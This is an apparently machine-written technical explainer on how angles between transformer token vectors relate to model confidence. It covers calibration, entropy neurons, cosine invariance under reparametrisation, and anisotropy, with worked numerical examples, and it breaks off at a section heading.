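# Angles between token representations in transformers and what they show about model confidence

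## Token vectors, the angles between them, and what confidence means

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token by a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. It then updates these vectors layer by layer and uses the last vector to predict the next token. Any two of these vectors form an angle, as two arrows on paper do. Researchers measure these angles to study how a model organises text internally, and several groups report that the angles vary with how confident the model is in its predictions. Most of that evidence comes from open-weight models such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, because anyone can run them and record their vectors.

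"Confidence" has at least five meanings in this literature, and one can measure angles between vectors in at least five different sets. Some findings that look contradictory concern different combinations of meaning and vector set.

### From a token to a probability

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions to one running vector. For the last token of the text "The capital of Australia is", the starting vector is the row for "is" in the model's embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row contains d numbers. The smallest GPT-2 has d = 768, while Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B, the four models that Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) studied in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations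 of Large Language Models*, all have d = 4096.

The vector at this position is called the residual stream from here on, because each layer adds to it instead of replacing it. The first addition comes from attention. Each layer contains several attention heads, and each head computes a "query" from the vector at the current position and a "key" from the vector at every position up to and including the current one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the results and turns them into weights that sum to 1. The head then multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a learned matrix and adds the weighted sum of the results to the residual stream. Information about "Australia" can reach the vector at "is" only through attention.

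The second addition comes from a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix. Writing x for the vector at one position, a layer does this:

x_mid = x_old + attention(x_old and the vectors at earlier positions)

x_new = x_mid + feed-forward(x_mid)

Pythia differs slightly because it adds the two outputs in parallel. The value of x after a given layer is the token's hidden state, or token representation, at that layer.

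Before each attention and feed-forward block, and once more before the output, modern models also make a normalised copy of the vector. The common LayerNorm procedure subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate. Ferrando and colleagues point out that, before the learned scale and shift, the result always lies on a sphere of radius √d. Llama 2 uses a variant, RMSNorm, that doesn't subtract the mean. With either procedure, multiplying a residual-stream vector by ten would leave the next block's input and output unchanged, though the output would be smaller relative to the vector it is added to. A block's input therefore depends mostly on the vector's direction, which is a good reason to compare token vectors by angle.

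At the end comes the unembedding matrix, which holds one output vector per vocabulary token. The dot product of the final normalised hidden state with a token's output vector is that token's logit, a raw score that depends on lengths as well as on the angle. The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / sum over all tokens j of exp(z(j))

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounded). To generate text, the system picks a token from this distribution, appends it, and runs the computation again.

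### Cosine similarity, and what chance looks like

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Take u = (1, 2, 2), v = (2, 1, 2) and w = (2, −2, 1), each of length 3. The dot product of u and v is 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their cosine is 8/9, or 0.89, and the angle between them is about 27 degrees. The dot product of u and w is 2 − 4 + 2 = 0, so they are at right angles. The cosine of v and w is 4/9, or 0.44. Cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so (10, 20, 20), which is 10 times u, has a cosine of 1 with u even though it is 27 units away. The vector v is only 1.4 units from u but has a lower cosine with it.

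Whether 0.44 is a high value depends on the number of dimensions, d. If two vectors point in random directions, with every direction equally likely, their average cosine is 0 by symmetry. To find the spread, we can rotate the axes so that the first vector lies along the first axis. If we also scale the second vector to length 1, the cosine is its first coordinate. The squares of its d coordinates sum to 1 and have equal averages, so each averages 1/d, and the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√d.

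| Dimensions d | Standard deviation of a random cosine | A cosine of 0.3, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.577 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 0.250 | 1.2 |
| 768 | 0.036 | 8.3 |
| 4096 | 0.016 | 19.2 |

A cosine of 0.44 between two random vectors is unremarkable in three dimensions, but in 768 dimensions nearly all random pairs lie within a few degrees of a right angle. Chance would practically never produce even a cosine of 0.3 there, although the corresponding angle of 73 degrees looks wide.

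Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) compared real models with this baseline in an appendix to *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*. They drew pairs of vectors from a normal distribution with no preferred direction and plotted their cosines for increasing values of d. At d = 16 the cosines still covered a broad part of the range from −1 to 1, but they moved closer to 0 as d increased. They then plotted the 95th percentile of these chance cosines (roughly 0.06 at d = 768, by the formula above) alongside the average cosines between hidden states in real transformers. The real averages were far too high to be due to chance. If anything, the threshold is higher than it needs to be, because it comes from single pairs, and an average over many random pairs would be much closer to 0.

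The baseline shows only whether two vectors are more aligned than random directions would be. Real token vectors lie in a narrow cone, so a cosine similarity of 0.3 can be common between unrelated tokens in a given model even though it would be extremely unlikely between random vectors.

### What "confidence" can mean

Suppose two models complete "The capital of Australia is" using a vocabulary of only four city names, to keep the arithmetic short. The correct answer is Canberra.

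| | Sydney | Canberra | Melbourne | Perth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Model B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The simplest measure of confidence is the probability of the top token, which is 0.95 for model A and 0.40 for model B. *SupportCal* (2026), a paper on calibrating models after fine-tuning, defines confidence this way. Next-token entropy uses the whole distribution. It is minus the sum of p × ln(p) over all tokens, and ranges from 0, when one token has all the probability, to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, here 1.39. Model A's entropy is 0.25 and model B's is 1.28. A higher top probability usually comes with lower entropy, but two distributions with the same top probability can have different entropies. If a model splits its probability evenly between two cities, the top probability is 0.5 and the entropy is 0.69. If it gives 0.5 to one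 city and divides the rest equally among the other three, the entropy is 1.24.

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "Canberra", the surprisal is 3.51 for model A and 0.92 for model B. The average surprisal over a text is the cross-entropy loss, which training reduces, and its exponential is the perplexity. A perplexity of 10 means that the model did as well, on average, as if it had chosen evenly among ten tokens each time. Entropy is easy to confuse with surprisal because it is the surprisal expected if the model's probabilities were right. For model A at this position, the actual surprisal is 14 times the entropy.

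Model A has the lower entropy but gives the wrong answer. Checking whether an answer is correct requires information from outside the distribution, and surprisal doesn't provide it. If the writer of a forum post mistakenly believes that Sydney is the capital and says so, model A predicts the false statement very well, with a surprisal of 0.05.

Calibration is a property of many predictions taken together. For example, a classifier that is 80% confident on a set of inputs should be right on 80% of them (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*). A single mistake at 0.95 therefore doesn't show that model A is miscalibrated, because a perfectly calibrated model gets one in twenty such predictions wrong. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, *SupportCal* sorts predictions into ten equal bins by confidence, takes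 the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions. If a model gives 100 answers at 0.95 and gets 70 right, and another 100 at 0.55 and gets 55 right, the gaps are 25 and 0 points, so the error is 12.5 points.

A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. If it assigns probability 0.5 to its choice on every yes-or-no question and gets half of them right, it is perfectly calibrated but no more accurate than coin flips. Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant, can improve calibration considerably without changing which answer ranks highest.

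In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) try to standardize the terms. They reserve "uncertainty" for the spread in the model's predictive state, which has no right answer to compare it with, and "confidence" for the model's belief that its prediction is correct, which can be checked against the outcome. Many papers use the two words interchangeably, so readers have to check which quantity the researchers computed.

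The Australian example is invented, but real models do the same thing. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) collected trivia questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, then varied the prompt around the question. Under a prompt that asked for accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B changed the national animal of Greenland from polar bear to arctic fox. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B made errors of this kind on 3% to 14% of the questions. In a further test that included the instruction-tuned versions of these models, 9% to 43% of such errors were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure. Low entropy therefore can't be taken as a sign that an answer is true. These last percentages are shares of the errors made on questions the model could answer, so they don't give the overall rate of confident mistakes.

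Entropy misleads in other ways too. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) notes that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions produces "I don't know" with low entropy, so entropy alone doesn't distinguish a refusal from a confident correct answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reported that larger models often wrote many different correct solutions to the same programming problem, which gives high entropy over answers even though the models can solve it. Differences in wording also raise entropy for short answers, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing but split the probability of the first token.

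Nakkiran and colleagues handled this by sampling many answers, grouping them by meaning and treating the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Across Qwen, Mistral, Llama and other models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, this confidence was reliably well calibrated only for base models (those with pretraining alone) that answered in a word or a sentence. Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, as did step-by-step reasoning before the answer. A link between angles and token probabilities in a base model may therefore be weak evidence of how often a chat model is right.

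### Which vectors to compare

Each run of a transformer produces one vector per token at every layer, and researchers usually run it on thousands of texts. Researchers who relate angles to confidence make five main choices.

| Vectors compared | What stays the same | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens of one prompt | text and layer | position |
| Final vectors of different contexts | layer | text |
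| Successive steps along a text | text and layer | position, in order |
| One token at different layers | text and position | layer |
| Repeated answers to one question | question and layer | sampled answer |

These are different measurements, and each may relate to confidence with a different sign. The first two have opposite signs. Viswanathan and colleagues took prompts of 1,024 tokens and estimated the intrinsic dimension of each prompt's cloud of token vectors, which is the number of dimensions the cloud fills locally. This measures spread without using cosines. Prompts with a higher dimension had a higher average surprisal, so more spread went with worse prediction. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, took one final vector from each of 100,000 text segments and averaged one minus the cosine over pairs of segments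 with similar perplexity. They found that more spread went with lower perplexity, which means better prediction.

That contrast alone is limited evidence because the two groups used different statistics, but shuffling experiments allow a cleaner comparison. When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled the tokens of a prompt, the intrinsic dimension within the prompt rose. Cheng and colleagues, whose earlier work they cite, also shuffled prompts but measured intrinsic dimension across the last tokens of many prompts, and it fell. Both experiments used the same kind of statistic and the same kind of disruption, but the result reversed with the choice of vectors.

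Subtracting each token's vector from the next one gives the steps of a path through the space, and the angle between consecutive steps is the path's curvature. For example, a path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) turns by 90 degrees. Adding the same vector to every hidden state would change the cosines between tokens but not the curvature, so curvature can behave quite differently from the cosine of neighbouring tokens.

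High cosines between one token's vectors at different layers are partly due to the architecture, because each layer adds its output to the existing vector. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (2022) cites earlier observations that the last layers often barely change the residual stream, which would mean that the prediction is largely fixed before the end. A small angle between the vectors at late layers indicates that the vector has mostly stopped changing, which can happen whether the model predicts Canberra or, wrongly, Sydney as the capital of Australia.

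Some methods measure confidence by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the hidden states of its answers. They treat a tight cluster as a sign of confidence, because answers that agree should have hidden states that lie close together. Liang and colleagues tested one of these methods, INSIDE, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam where each answer is a single letter, INSIDE separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, because the sampled answers had nearly identical hidden states whether or not they were correct.

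## How an angle becomes a probability at the output

Because a logit is a dot product, we can split it into two lengths and a cosine. With h for the final hidden state and u(i) for the output vector of token i, also called its unembedding vector:

logit(i) = |h| × |u(i)| × cos(h, u(i)) + b(i)

The last term is a constant bias, which many models leave out. An example with a vocabulary of three tokens, unembedding vectors of length 1, and no biases shows what the other terms do.

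| Length of h | Cosines with the three tokens | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 9, 5, 1 | 0.98, 0.018, 0.0003 |
| 2 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.61, 0.27, 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.18, 0.10, 0.02 | 1.8, 1.0, 0.2 | 0.61, 0.27, 0.12 |

Dividing the hidden state's length by five has the same effect as dividing all its cosines by five. Either change raises the entropy from 0.09 to 0.91 and keeps the tokens in the same order.

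Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. With unembedding vectors of length 1 and no biases, token i is exp(|h| × (cos(i) − cos(j))) times as probable as token j. Confidence therefore depends on the gap between the highest cosine and the others, so a high cosine alone isn't enough. With |h| = 10, cosines of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 would give probabilities of 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30.

The lengths of the unembedding vectors also affect the logits. If the second token's vector had length 2, its logit in the first row would be 10 instead of 5, and it would have a higher logit than the first token despite its wider angle.

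### The final normalisation fixes the length

We can move the learned scale of the final normalisation into the unembedding matrix by multiplying each column by the matching scale factor. The learned shift then becomes a fixed bias for each token. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) did this before analysing their models in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

After the final normalization, the hidden state has practically the same length, √d, in every context. This length is 27.7 in GPT-2 Small and 64 in a model with 4096 dimensions. The biases and the lengths of the unembedding vectors don't depend on the context either. So if a model is confident in one context and unsure in another, the difference must come almost entirely from the angles between the hidden state and the unembedding vectors.

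At these lengths, small differences in cosine make large differences in probability. If unembedding vectors have length 1, a token whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's is 16 times as probable in GPT-2 Small, and about 600 times as probable at length 64. But the small probabilities of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens add up. If all the other tokens had the same cosine, the top token would need a lead of 0.47 to reach a probability of 0.9. That lead is 13 times the standard deviation of the cosine between two random vectors in 768 dimensions. Real unembedding vectors vary in length, so these figures only indicate the scale.

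The cosine between two contexts' hidden states is a less direct guide to the output probabilities, because two states with a cosine near 1 can still give quite different predictions. For example, two states of length 27.7 with a cosine of 0.99 are 3.9 units apart. If that difference lies along one token's unembedding vector, and that vector has length 1, the token's logit changes by 3.9, which multiplies its odds against a token with an unchanged logit by about 50.

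### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in the last layer seem to adjust confidence by moving the hidden state away from all the unembedding vectors. A neuron here is a unit in the middle of a feed-forward network. The network multiplies the neuron's activation, a single number, by a fixed output vector and adds the result to the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons in GPT-2 with unusually long output vectors that hardly affected the logits directly. Gurnee and colleagues later found them independently and named them entropy neurons. These neurons were puzzling because training penalises large weights, so a long output vector should have some use.

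Stolfo and colleagues worked out how these neurons operate. For each last-layer neuron in GPT-2 Small, they computed the cosine between its output vector and every unembedding vector, then took the variance of those cosines. A low variance means the neuron shifts all logits by similar amounts, which softmax mostly cancels out. Six neurons had both a low variance and a long output vector.

Singular value decomposition splits the unembedding matrix into 768 perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly it affects the logits. The values drop sharply to nearly zero around the 755th direction. About a dozen directions therefore have almost no effect on any logit, and the output vectors of the entropy neurons lie almost entirely in the space these directions span.

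A vector in an ignored direction can still affect the output through the normalisation. Suppose the hidden state has length 10 and a neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 10 in an ignored direction. The hidden state's dot products with the unembedding vectors stay the same, but its length grows to 14.1. Normalisation then shrinks it back to 10, which multiplies every logit by 0.71. In the three-token example, the logits fall from 9, 5 and 1 to 6.4, 3.5 and 0.7, and the top probability falls from 0.98 to 0.94. An added vector of length 49 would divide every logit by five and give the flat distribution in the table. The added vector tilts the hidden state towards a direction perpendicular to all the unembedding vectors, so its cosines with them all shrink by the same factor.

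The same mechanism can raise the cosine between two contexts while lowering the model's confidence in both. If two hidden states of length 10 are at right angles, adding the same ignored vector of length 10 to each raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5 and makes both predictions flatter.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did this once normally and once with the normalisation's divisor frozen at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, freezing the divisor removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found broadly consistent results in GPT-2 Medium, Pythia 410M and 1B, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

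The strongest of the six neurons in GPT-2 Small slightly increases the loss when the model is right, but prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It matters most in repeated text, where the next token is easy to copy from earlier. Stolfo and colleagues fed the model the same 100 tokens twice in a row. When they capped the neuron's activation during the repeat at its average over the first 100 tokens, the entropy fell by up to 70%.

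The same researchers also found "token frequency neurons", which they studied mainly in Pythia 410M. These neurons raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency in the training text. When they shift the prediction towards the overall token frequencies, the entropy usually rises. These neurons change the logits directly, so a uniform shrinking of the cosines accounts for only part of how models regulate confidence.

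### Later work on entropy neurons

If entropy neurons depend on normalisation, they should stop working without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced the variable divisor in every LayerNorm of GPT-2 with a constant, one block at a time, and fine-tuned the model after each change. Setting the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons to their averages increased the loss in the original GPT-2 Medium but had no effect in the version without LayerNorm.

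That version was also more confident and less well calibrated. Its average entropy was 2.53 instead of 2.86, and its expected calibration error was 0.034, against roughly 0.02 for the original. But its average loss was only 0.025 higher than that of a model Baroni and colleagues fine-tuned with LayerNorm intact. They suspect that the entropy neurons explain only part of the overconfidence, because the other components also had to process inputs of more variable length. The experiment confirms how the neurons work but doesn't isolate their contribution to calibration.

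Entropy neurons also affect which token is most probable, though rarely. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, gave models prompts such as "Kentucky's official language is Japanese. Kentucky's official language is". Phi-1.5 normally completed this with "English", but it switched to "Japanese" when they replaced the activations of 12 entropy neurons with averages. Among prompts where Phi-1.5 had given neither the remembered answer nor the one in the prompt, 2.5% switched to copying the prompt, compared with 0.3% for random sets of neurons. Among prompts where it had given the remembered answer, only 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2% for random sets.

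Tighidet and colleagues also found that the entropy neurons of Llama-3-8B have shorter output vectors than its other neurons, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-2. A search for long output vectors could therefore miss entropy neurons in newer models.

Entropy neurons probably don't explain why chat models are calibrated differently from base models. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) selected ten entropy neurons in each model and found that base models and their post-trained versions mostly had the same ones, with very similar weights. But neurons with similar weights could still fire at different strengths.

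### Cosines between unembedding vectors

Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proved that the cosine between two tokens' unembedding vectors provides no information about the probabilities the model gives them, so a high cosine doesn't mean the probabilities are similar. The proof uses the fact that adding the same constant to all logits doesn't change the softmax probabilities. If we add the same vector c to every unembedding vector, every logit changes by h · c. This amount varies with the context but is the same for every token, so the probabilities stay the same. The cosines between unembedding vectors do change, and we can choose c to make the cosine of any two different vectors 1 or −1.

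For example, take two tokens with unembedding vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose cosine is 0.8, and a hidden state of (3, 1).

| Vector subtracted from both | First token | Second token | Their cosine | Logits | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.8 | 7, 5 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 | 1, −1 | 0.88, 0.12 |
| (3, 0) | (−1, 1) | (−2, 2) | 1 | −2, −4 | 0.88, 0.12 |

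Both subtracted vectors lie on the line through (2, 1) and (1, 2). Subtracting a point on this line moves the line so that it passes through the origin. If the point lies between (2, 1) and (1, 2), the two resulting vectors are on opposite sides of the origin and their cosine is −1. If it lies beyond either of them, the resulting vectors are on the same side and their cosine is 1. The construction works in any number of dimensions and for every hidden state, not just (3, 1).

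The shift also changes the angle between the hidden state and a token's vector. In the three rows above, the cosine between the hidden state (3, 1) and the first token's vector is 0.99, 0.45 and −0.45, but the token's probability is always 0.88. The logit formula at the start of this section holds in every row, with a different split between lengths and cosines. Cosines between a mid-layer state and the predicted token's unembedding vector are ambiguous in the same way.

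Centring the unembedding vectors, which means subtracting their average from each one, makes the cosines well defined, because every shifted version of a model then gives the same centred vectors. The cosines still don't determine the probabilities, as Nielsen notes, and giving the vectors a fixed length doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model has only four tokens, with unembedding vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). These are already centred and all have length 1. The first two are at right angles, but a hidden state of (5, 5) gives each of their tokens a probability of almost exactly 0.5.

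A high cosine doesn't guarantee similar probabilities either. Two unembedding vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.99 differ by a vector of length 0.14. If a hidden state of length 64 points along that difference, the two tokens' logits differ by 9, and one token is more than 8,000 times as probable as the other.

The differences between unembedding vectors are more informative, because adding the same vector to every unembedding vector doesn't change them. Nielsen and Grivas (2026) proved in a later version of the work, *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, that the cosines between all such differences determine which rankings of the tokens a softmax model can produce, while the cosines between the vectors themselves don't. Suppose three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). A fourth token at (1, 1) ranks first when the hidden state is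 (1, 1). If we move the fourth token to (0.4, 0.4), the cosines between the token vectors stay the same, but no hidden state can rank it above all the others.

Nielsen and Grivas found that ordinary cosines are more useful for sigmoid classifiers, which decide separately whether each label applies. In these classifiers, the cosines between the labels' vectors determine which combinations of labels are possible. Language models use softmax to predict the next token, so this exception doesn't apply to their probabilities.

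### Cosines between hidden states

Shifting the unembedding vectors doesn't change the hidden states, so Nielsen's theorem doesn't cover them, but a separate argument does. If we multiply every hidden state by an invertible matrix D and the unembedding matrix by the inverse of D, the two changes cancel in every dot product, so all the logits stay the same.

To see how much this can change a cosine, let D have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0.1). It leaves the hidden state (1, 0) where it is and moves (0, 1) to (1, 0.1), which raises the cosine between the two states from 0 to 0.995. A token's unembedding vector (2, 1) becomes (2, −10), so its logits for the two states remain 2 and 1.

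Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, tested this on two small image classifiers. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the transformation changed the cosine between pairs of hidden states by 0.13 on average without changing any prediction. About eight of each state's ten nearest neighbours by cosine stayed the same. In a convolutional network, the average change was 0.05, with a similar effect on the neighbours. Neither network was a transformer, and Cain chose the matrices himself. The experiments confirm that cosines can change without affecting predictions, but they don't show that training produces arbitrary cosines.

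Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus made a similar point in 2024 about matrix factorisation, a method behind many recommender systems. It gives each user and each item a vector, and predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors. Multiplying one coordinate of all the user vectors by 10 and dividing the same coordinate of all the item vectors by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it can change the cosine between two items. Items at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, and dividing their second coordinates by 10 raises it to 0.98. If the training objective depends only on the dot products, both sets of vectors are equally good solutions, so the cosine between two items depends on which solution training finds.

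Bouhsine (2026) accepts this result in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* but attributes it to the training objective, not the cosine. If training forces all item vectors to have length 1, rescaling a coordinate breaks that constraint, which rules out the alternative solutions. Normalising the vectors after training does not fix the problem, because the arbitrary scaling has already changed their directions.

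A transformer applies its final normalisation during training, so the normalisation removes some of the freedom in the matrix argument. How much it removes depends on where we measure the hidden states.

Most matrices D no longer preserve the output when we apply them before the normalisation. A general matrix stretches some vectors more than others, so the normalisation divides them by different amounts, which no single change to the unembedding matrix can undo. For RMSNorm, once we have moved the learned scale into the unembedding matrix, the only matrices that still preserve the output are rotations, reflections and uniform rescalings, none of which changes the cosine between two vectors.

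LayerNorm subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates, so adding the same number to every coordinate doesn't change the output. It can, however, change the cosine between two vectors. For example, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1) are at right angles, but adding 3 to every coordinate raises their cosine from 0 to 0.95. Subtracting each vector's own average before computing cosines removes this problem.

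Multiplying a coordinate's learned scale factor in the normalisation by 10 and dividing the matching column of the unembedding matrix by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged. This is the same rescaling that Steck and colleagues described, and it changes the cosines between the scaled hidden states. It's therefore safer to measure cosines before the learned scale is applied.

*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports that the average cosine between hidden states drops at the last layer of language models, most clearly in Pythia, and attributes this to the final LayerNorm. Someone who plots cosines by layer could mistake the drop for a change in what the model has computed.

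Training may also favour some versions of a model over others that give the same predictions. For example, a penalty on large weights pushes training towards shorter unembedding vectors. Cosines in a trained model can therefore carry useful information and may correlate with confidence, but that correlation has to be established by measurement because the probabilities alone don't imply it.

### Choosing how to measure angles

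One response is to use only measures that stay the same when the predictions do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from this requirement when they compare the representations of different models. Some researchers rank models by the distances between unembedding vectors. These distances meet the requirement only in part, because they stay the same when all the vectors are shifted together but not when the vectors are multiplied by a general matrix D.

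A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, can adapt to any invertible matrix, so it can find information that cosines miss. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) found that linear probes could read persona information from the hidden states of multi-turn dialogues in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, but ordinary cosines failed to show it. The paper recommends reporting the results of both methods.

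Another response is to keep the cosine but replace the ordinary dot product with a different inner product when computing lengths and angles. Cain discusses whitening, which rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in all directions. The cosine then no longer depends on D, but it depends on the texts that supplied the hidden states. Whitening also magnifies directions in which the hidden states barely vary, whether or not those directions affect the output.

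Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, chose an inner product based on the unembedding vectors instead. They wanted concepts that can vary independently, such as a word's language and its grammatical gender, to be at right angles. Their inner product for unembedding vectors uses the inverse of the covariance matrix of those vectors over the whole vocabulary. They tested it on Llama 2 7B.

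The matching inner product for hidden states uses the covariance matrix C itself:

⟨h, k⟩ = hᵀ C k

If we ignore biases, this inner product is the covariance, over all tokens in the vocabulary, between the logits that h produces and the logits that k produces. The cosine based on it is the ordinary correlation between those two lists of logits. The correlation stays the same if we add the same vector to every unembedding vector, or if we apply an invertible matrix to the representations and compensate for it in the unembedding. The directions that entropy neurons use contribute little to the correlation because they barely affect the logits.

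Even this cosine measures only whether two contexts favour the same tokens. The logits 9, 5 and 1 and the logits 1.8, 1.0 and 0.2 have a correlation of 1, although the top probability is 0.98 for the first set and 0.61 for the second. The hidden state's length under the new inner product reflects this difference in confidence, because it equals the standard deviation of the logits over the vocabulary.

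## Why most token vectors point in similar directions, and how to correct for it

Two random directions in 768 dimensions are almost at right angles, but two token vectors from a trained model usually aren't, even when they come from unrelated texts. Researchers call this uneven use of directions anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured it in GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that reads text in both directions) and ELMo (a recurrent network). Ethayarajh sampled 1,000 word occurrences from different sentences and averaged the cosines between them at each layer. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12, the last.

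The average cosine between random pairs of token vectors in a layer changes how we should read every other cosine from that layer. Suppose a word's vectors in two different sentences have a cosine of 0.95. They are nearly identical if random pairs average 0, but if random pairs average 0.99, they are less alike than an average random pair, as Ethayarajh points out.

### The arithmetic of a shared component

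Adding the same vector to every token vector is enough to produce a high average cosine. Write each token vector as c + r, where c is the same for all tokens and r is the token's individual part. Let c have length 3 and each r have length 1. In a space with many dimensions, the individual parts of unrelated tokens are nearly at right angles to each other and to c. The dot product of two token vectors is then about 9 and the square of each length is about 10, so their cosine is about 0.9. Subtracting c from both leaves only the individual parts, whose cosine is about 0.

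The shared vector also narrows the gap in cosine between related and unrelated tokens. If the individual parts of two tokens have cosine s, their raw cosine is 0.9 + 0.1 × s. Even two tokens whose individual parts point in opposite directions have a raw cosine of 0.8.

If the shared vector is m times as long as the individual parts, the cosine between unrelated tokens is m² / (m² + 1). A cosine of 0.6, as in GPT-2, requires a shared vector only 1.2 times as long, while 0.99 requires one about ten times as long.

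*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures the shared part more directly, by dividing the length of the mean vector by the average length of the vectors. In the example, this ratio is 3/√10, or 0.95. If all vectors have the same length, the square of this ratio equals the average cosine over all pairs.

Other measures of isotropy can give a different result from the average cosine. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) also uses IsoScore, which is 1 when the vectors vary equally in all dimensions and doesn't change when all of them shift together. If the individual parts in the example spread out evenly, IsoScore would be close to 1 despite the average cosine of 0.9. Researchers could therefore call the same vectors isotropic or highly anisotropic, depending on which measure they use.

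### What later models show

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) repeated the measurement on 500,000 random token pairs from Wikipedia. GPT-2's average fell from 0.61 in layer 2 to 0.46 in layer 8, then rose to 0.89 in the last layer. These values differ from Ethayarajh's, which shows that the average depends partly on the texts used. XLNet, another transformer, reached 0.98 in its second-to-last layer, while BERT never exceeded 0.51. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector, averaged 0.13 and 0.10.

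Many current models have high average cosines too. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) found high cosines between unrelated questions in every model it tested, with averages above 0.90 for several Qwen models. In Llama models, *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) found that similarity rises sharply at the second layer and then decreases. But Machina and Mercer (2024) found in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers* that the large Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces. A threshold such as "a cosine above 0.8 means similar" therefore can't carry over from one model to another.

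Before the first layer, the picture is different. Shravan (2026), in *Kronecker Embeddings*, compared the input embedding tables of six models.

| Model | Average raw cosine | Length of the mean vector |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | 0.45 | 2.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 21.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

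The cosines don't support Shravan's conclusion, based on the mean vectors, that GPT-OSS-120B is about 60 times as anisotropic as any other model in the set except SmolLM2. Multiplying every embedding by 100 makes the mean vector 100 times as long but doesn't change the angles between embeddings. GPT-OSS-120B's embeddings are probably just much longer, since its average cosine is lower than Llama's.

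Five of the six tables have low average cosines. If Qwen3-32B resembles the Qwen models in the code-switching study, most of the alignment in its hidden states must arise inside the network rather than in its input table.

### Rare tokens and the optimiser

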